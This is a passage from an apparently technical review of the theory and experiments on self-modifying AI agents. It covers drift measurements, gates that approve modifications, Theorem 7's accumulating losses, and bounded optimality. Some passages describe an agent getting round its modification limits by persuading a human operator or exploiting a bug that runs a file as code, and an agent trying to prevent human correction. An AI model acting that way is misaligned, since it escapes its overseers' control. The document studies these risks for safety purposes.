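*SAHOO* directly tracks change over many cycles. It used the language model Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 improvement cycles on each. Its drift index combines changes in the meaning, vocabulary, structure and statistical distribution of outputs, and gives meaning the most weight. The index rose at first and levelled off after three to five cycles. It trended upwards on 68 tasks and was flat or falling on 121. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. On the truthfulness tasks, the system also broke its rules 170 times, mostly by making things up.

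These results are weak evidence that drift stays limited. The system stopped work on a task when the index passed a threshold, so the experiment could not show what would have happened next. Each series of cycles also covered a single task, and drift could behave differently across a long series of different tasks. The paper also gives two conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled down, 27.5% and 91.5%.

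Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code mostly report gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its scores in 80 rounds. Pu and colleagues describe SICA, a related coding agent whose score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 modifications. These figures can't reliably show a decline, because a peak score omits any later fall and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lets it continue from a good agent after a bad modification. The Hyperagents experiment ran for 100 rounds and included a comparison with a fixed method of improvement, but that comparison tests whether changing the method helps, not whether losses accumulate.

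Gao and colleagues' greedy gate provides the clearest evidence that losses accumulate. In the experiment with 20 reused examples, its score on other questions fell by about 7 points between the first and tenth rounds. In the main experiments, its scores rose quickly and later declined, but ended far above where they started. The reported results do not show whether each loss made the next one larger.

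These experiments neither show nor rule out the exponential growth that Theorem 7 permits. For the plant robot with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss grows by a factor of about 24 in 30 steps, but only from 0.1% to 2.4% of the ceiling. A score based on 300 tasks can have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so a 30-round experiment would probably miss a loss this small.

The tests also measure only what the current version does, so the first 66 policies in the chain that reaches the bound would all tie. A gate that requires a strict improvement would be very unlikely to accept the next policy. TRUST counts a tie as evidence that the candidate is not much worse, and with η = 0.5 and fresh tasks, 86 ties in a row are enough to reach 100. Given enough test tasks, TRUST could approve every step until the watering was about to stop.

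A modification can raise the agent's current score and still leave it with worse successors, so requiring strict improvement does not entirely remove the problem. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives an example in which the first modification is a real improvement, but the improved agent can no longer produce any modification that meets the gate's targets.

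## When a result about unlimited agents holds for limited ones

Experiments on current systems are too short and too noisy to show whether losses grow as Theorem 7 permits, so the case for applying that theorem, or any of the others, to a real machine has to rest on argument. The usual argument is that a limited agent is a special case of an unlimited one. Whether this argument works depends on the limit and on the logical form of the result.

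### Which results carry over

An upper bound on loss that holds for every agent in a class also holds for every agent in a smaller class within it. A worst-case example may not carry over, because the smaller class may not include the agent in the example. Limiting the available modifications or computing time makes the class smaller. Allowing larger errors makes it bigger, because every agent within 0.01 of the best is also within 0.02 of it. An example of failure therefore still holds when larger errors are allowed, but an upper bound may not.

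Impossibility results for gates show that for every gate, some modification defeats it. Such a result still holds for weaker gates but may not hold for weaker modifications. The limited machine must also be able to run a safe design, and the design must stay safe when the machine makes mistakes.

The table shows whether each kind of result carries over to the limited agent.

| Result | Fewer modifications | Less computation | Larger errors |
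|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on loss | Yes, if the agent can still keep its first policy. Otherwise every remaining option may be poor. | Only if the agent stays as accurate as the proof assumes. A hurried search may not. | No. The bound has to allow for the larger error. |
| Impossibility | Not always. The modifications that cause the failure may be gone. | Yes, if only the gate has less. Not always, if the programs it judges have less too. | Yes, if the task stays the same. Designers who tolerate mistakes may have set an easier task. |
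| Worst-case example | Only if the agent can still select the policies in it. | Only if the agent has time to run those policies. | Yes. An agent that may make large errors may also make small ones. |
| Safe design | Only if the design is still available. | Not always. It may be too slow to run. | Not always. It may need exact choices. |

Limiting an agent to a short list of modifications can remove an impossibility completely. If an agent can only ever choose among 100 programs, there are 10,000 pairs of current program and replacement. A table with the correct verdict for each pair is a sound and complete gate. Such a table exists even if nobody knows how to fill it in.

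Tolerating mistakes helps only for some kinds of mistake. A gate is easy to build if it may reject good modifications, but for unrestricted programs it is still impossible to build one that uses coin flips and gives the wrong verdict on any given modification at most a third of the time.

Slow hardware does little to prevent the worst-case example for Theorem 7. The policies in its chain only have to count to 66, so almost any machine could run them.

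### Agents with fewer modifications to choose from

Everitt and colleagues deliberately overestimate the agent's ability to modify itself. They reason that the safety result of Theorem 16 also applies to less capable agents, because those agents have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. Tětek and colleagues likewise state that worst-case results for an agent with unlimited choice hold for agents with limited choice.

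Upper bounds proved for unlimited agents also hold for limited ones if the agent has the option of staying as it is. In the model, an agent stays as it is by selecting its current policy again, which requires that policy to have a name. An agent whose current policy has no name must switch to a different one. Theorem 16 avoids this problem by assuming that the first policy has a name.

Two menus for the plant robot show the difference. The first contains two policies, *W* (always water) and *L* (always wait), and the robot starts with *W*. Keeping *W* is worth 9 and switching to *L* is worth 5.4, so a perfect optimiser keeps *W*. Its safety doesn't depend on which other policies are on the menu. A policy that can always select itself again can produce any sequence of world actions. If it is also the best choice after every history, no other policy is worth more, so designers can delete any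 of the others without weakening the theorem.

The second menu contains *L* and a policy *A*, which waters on odd-numbered days and waits on even-numbered ones. The robot's first policy is not on the menu, perhaps because the manufacturer no longer supports that version. The best choice on day 1 is to water and select *A*, which is worth 7.1. On day 2 the robot waits, and its future is worth 6.9, compared with 9 if it watered every day. The robot loses 2.1 even though it made the best choice on its menu, whereas a perfect optimiser that could choose any modification would lose nothing.

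This does not refute Theorem 7, which compares the robot with the best possible policy, not just the best one on its menu. The robot falls 1.9 short of the best possible policy on day 1, so it is an ε-optimizer only for ε = 1.9 or more. With ε = 1.9, the theorem permits a loss of 1.9/0.9, or about 2.1, on day 2, which is exactly the robot's loss. A shorter menu does not change the formula but can raise ε.

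Nor does a short menu with "no change" on it rule out the exponential decline. Take the version of the robot that gets a utility of 1 for watering and 0 for waiting, with ε = 0.01. Let the menu contain two policies:

- *C* waters up to step 66, waits from then on, and always selects itself.
- *F* always waters. It selects *C* at step 1 and itself at any other step.

*F* is within 0.01 of the best after every history. Yet a robot that starts with *F* switches to *C* at once and has lost everything by step 67, just like the robot with the endless list of policies. If the available policies were *W* and *L* instead, a robot that started with *W* would never lose anything. The danger depends on which modifications are available, and two can be enough to cause it.

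### The case for studying unlimited agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky defends the study of agents with unlimited computing power by arguing that any program that solves a problem on an ordinary computer would also solve it on an infinitely powerful one. So if nobody can solve a problem even with infinite computing power, nobody can solve it with less.

His main illustration is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton, and argued that no machine could play the game. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas a chess position doesn't determine the next move. Poe was right that the Turk contained a hidden person, but wrong that no machine could play chess.

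In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly by searching every possible continuation, a finite task because the rules limit the length of a game. No computer could run it, but Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what a chess program had to work out. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion only in 1997, after programmers had added ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

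This argument is about understanding, and it does not imply that a solution for an unlimited machine will work on a real one. Yudkowsky acknowledges several pitfalls. Nobody can run the programs, so mistakes may go unnoticed. A theorist may also simplify away what makes the problem hard. For example, an agent could check a successor by simulating it exactly, but then the agent has to be larger than the successor, which excludes most of the successors worth building. Theorem 16 is open to a similar objection, since it assumes that the agent already knows the value of every policy.

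Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), are more sceptical. They argue that much of AI research had aimed at programs that would *eventually* make the right choice. A chess program of this kind may take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose a move and lose on time because it ignores the clock. They suspect, though they admit they have no proof, that such programs may be poor starting points for designing ones that work within real limits.

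### When the other side is limited too

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the problem stays the same as computing power changes. But the problem may change if the extra power also goes to an opponent or to the program the agent has to judge.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, say 100. If their reasoning has no limits, each will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, or in round 98, and so on back to the start. Limited players can do better. Suppose each player is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. If that number is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the players have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Abraham Neyman put forward this theorem in 1985, and Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved it in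 1994.

The simplest case is a machine with 50 states, which cannot count to 100. Suppose it cooperates for 99 rounds with a partner that always cooperates. By round 51 it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it can only repeat what it has already done. So it cannot wait until round 100, the last round, to betray its partner. The unlimited players cannot cooperate because each faces an unlimited opponent.

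Automated gates are another example, because a candidate with a time limit cannot contradict a gate it has no time to run. This helps only if the limit applies to the candidates. Limiting only the gate would make the designers' task harder. *The Self-Improvement Problem* leaves open which restrictions restore which guarantees, and suggests studying gates with more computing power than the proposer.

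Limiting both sides may also leave the outcome uncertain. When an agent and its successor can both use only short proofs, Löb's theorem no longer makes trust impossible in every case, but nobody knows how long the proofs would need to be.

### Assumptions that real machines may break

The theorems also rely on assumptions unrelated to how powerful the agent is. The most basic is that the agent is clearly separate from its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate model of it, and her own decision is one of the facts about that world.

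Everitt et al. and Tětek et al. both model agents like Alexei. For an agent like Emmy, the limits on loss from a wrong belief may guarantee very little, because they hold only if the belief is nearly right after every possible history. Even "the best available action" can be hard to define, as Demski and Garrabrant show with an agent that knows its own program and can take either \$5 or \$10.

The agent looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the \$5, I get $x$, and if I take the \$10, I get $y$", with $x$ greater than $y$. If it finds one, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get \$0."

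1. If *P* has a proof and the agent finds it, the agent takes the \$5.
2. The first half of *P* is then true. So is the second half, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. The agent's theory can therefore prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.

If the agent searches long enough, it finds this proof and takes the \$5 instead of the \$10 it would have taken after a short search, so more computation leads to a worse choice here. An ε-optimizer must choose an action within ε of the best one, but that standard means little without an account of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

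Modification-independence may fail just because installing a new policy takes time. Suppose the original plant robot has to wait one step whenever it changes policy, and loses 0.4 in expected utility by waiting. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, before step 37 the robot cannot make a change that brings no benefit, because the discounted loss is more than its permitted error. From step 37 on, it can. The loss therefore delays the decline but doesn't prevent it, and it also reduces the net benefit of restoring an earlier policy.

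Tětek and colleagues leave out correction by people, which could improve the guarantee considerably. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an operator restores a policy that, after every history, is within 0.01 of the best. The agent's expected loss between restorations is then at most 1.7 if the operator does this every 50 steps, and at most 0.026 if they do it every ten. However, an operator who responds to the agent's modifications makes the environment depend on them, so modification-independence no longer holds. An agent that expects a correction may also try to prevent it.

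Finally, Tětek and colleagues assume exponential discounting, which they note is the only kind that uses the same rule at every step and keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time. Suppose instead that the robot divides utility by one plus the number of steps of delay, and that it can have a utility of 0.5 at step 10 or 0.7 at step 11. From step 1, these are worth 0.050 and 0.064, so the robot prefers to wait for the 0.7. At step 10, they are worth 0.50 and 0.35, so it prefers to take the 0.5. A perfect optimiser would therefore install a successor at step 1 that will wait. By the preferences it would otherwise have had at step 10, this modification loses 0.15 in utility. Theorem 16 no longer holds, even though the robot has made no mistake.

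### How a small ability to self-modify can grow

If designers rely on a short menu of modifications that they have checked, they have checked only what the agent can do in one step. Suppose the plant robot's program is 1,000 bits long and the robot can change one bit at a time. At each step it has 1,001 options, including no change. Within 1,000 steps it could turn into any of the $2^{1000}$ programs of that length. Some sequences of changes would fail, because every program along the way has to keep running and make the next change, but many may still work.

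Indirect means can be much faster. Tětek and colleagues mention influencing people, exploiting bugs, shaping the development of a future AI system, and exploiting the physical limits of the hardware. If the robot cannot touch its code but can send messages to a gardener who can, one persuasive message may be enough to get any program installed. Or if the robot has permission to edit a file of watering times, and a bug makes the computer run text in that file as code, the robot can run any program that fits in the file.

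The robot can use these routes only if it discovers them, so a restriction that holds for a simple agent may fail for one with more knowledge and computing power. The routes also don't fit the formal model well, because it treats actions in the world, such as sending a message, as separate from modifications.

Any guarantee that depends on the short menu of modifications lasts only until the agent finds a way around that limit. Upper bounds for an unlimited choice of modifications would still hold, so they are worth calculating even for agents that seem tightly restricted. Tětek and colleagues also suspect that, without outside correction, the exponential decline would appear in many realistic models over a long enough time, but they add that this intuition needs further checking.

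### Theories that begin with the limits

Instead of starting from a perfect agent and adding faults, a theorist can start from the machine. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine $M$ that can run a finite set of programs $\mathcal{L}_M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A program is *bounded-optimal* if it is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V$ is the expected utility of running the program on that machine, including the effects of any delay. Because the definition ranks programs and not actions, at least one program always meets it.

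The best program for a slow machine may be quite different from the best one for a fast machine. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose one procedure takes 7 seconds and is right 70% of the time, while another takes 5 seconds and is right 50% of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an unfinished letter counts for nothing. The slower procedure finishes in time for 30% of letters and sorts 21% correctly. The faster one finishes in time for 50% and sorts 25% correctly. On a machine four times as fast, the slower procedure is better because it sorts 58% of letters correctly, compared with 44% for the faster one.

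They also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on a machine $k$ times as fast, it would do at least as well in all sufficiently complex environments as any rival on the original machine. Like an ε-optimizer's shortfall in value, the shortfall in speed that this standard allows can accumulate. If each successor needed a machine four times as fast to match its predecessor, the tenth would need one about a million times as fast to match the original program.

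Russell and Subramanian left self-modification for future work. They expected that a learning agent with too little memory would have to rewrite itself as its program became obsolete. Orseau and Ring later applied bounded optimality to agents that choose their next policy within fixed limits on time and memory. They then let the environment decide which policy actually runs. In their final version, the environment also does all the agent's computing, and designers choose only the initial program.

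Orseau and Ring use the example of a pattern in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Utility is 1 as long as part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Other patterns may drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial program keeps it intact for longest on average. This model requires neither a clear boundary between agent and environment nor modification-independence. Orseau and Ring define the best agent but do not prove how much a nearly optimal one could lose.

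Even the best agent under such limits may do badly on particular occasions. Suppose the plant robot has room for only one rule, and watering is harmful on the one day in 1,000 when it is frosty. The best rule is to water every day. On a frosty day, "do not water" would be a better rule and just as short, but the robot has no room for an instruction to switch. No result like Theorem 16 can hold for this robot, because a program that is best at the start can be far from best later.

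Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, limit the number of options that an agent can examine. The agent draws policies at random from a distribution $Q$, which represents its prior knowledge of which ones are good. It accepts the first that passes a random test, and better policies are more likely to pass. The probability that it ends up with policy π is proportional to

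$$Q(\pi)\,e^{\alpha U(\pi)},$$

where $U$ is the policy's utility and α is the agent's degree of rationality. If α is 0, the agent accepts whatever it draws. If α is very large, it almost always finds the best policy. Choosing in this way maximises a quantity called *free energy*,

$$\sum_\pi P(\pi)\,U(\pi) \;-\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_\pi P(\pi)\ln\frac{P(\pi)}{Q(\pi)},$$

which is expected utility minus a charge for moving the choice probabilities $P$ away from $Q$. Performance depends on the share of good policies among those the agent might draw and not on their total number, so a longer menu does no harm if it contains the same proportion of good policies.

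Ortega and colleagues apply the theory to single decisions and to sequences of decisions, but not to an agent's choice of its own successor. Tětek and colleagues call the theory a promising model for future work on self-modification. A calculation for the plant robot suggests how much the results could differ from those for ε-optimizers.

Suppose half of the policies the robot might draw wait forever, like *L*. The other half water and then choose a successor in the same way. Let $U$ be value divided by its ceiling of 10. If good successors never made mistakes, watering and selecting one would give $U = 0.90$, while watering and selecting *L* would give $U = 0.54$. With α = 10, the chance of selecting *L* would be 2.7%.

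But the good successors face the same choice. Their possible mistakes make them less valuable, which narrows the gap between the two options and makes a mistake more likely at every step. Once the robot takes this into account, the chance of selecting *L* settles at about 25% per step. With α = 20, it settles at 0.08% per step, or about 5% over 66 steps.

Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In this example, with α = 10, the robot becomes much less careful when it allows for its successors' mistakes, because a successor that will probably fail soon is worth little more than one that has already failed.
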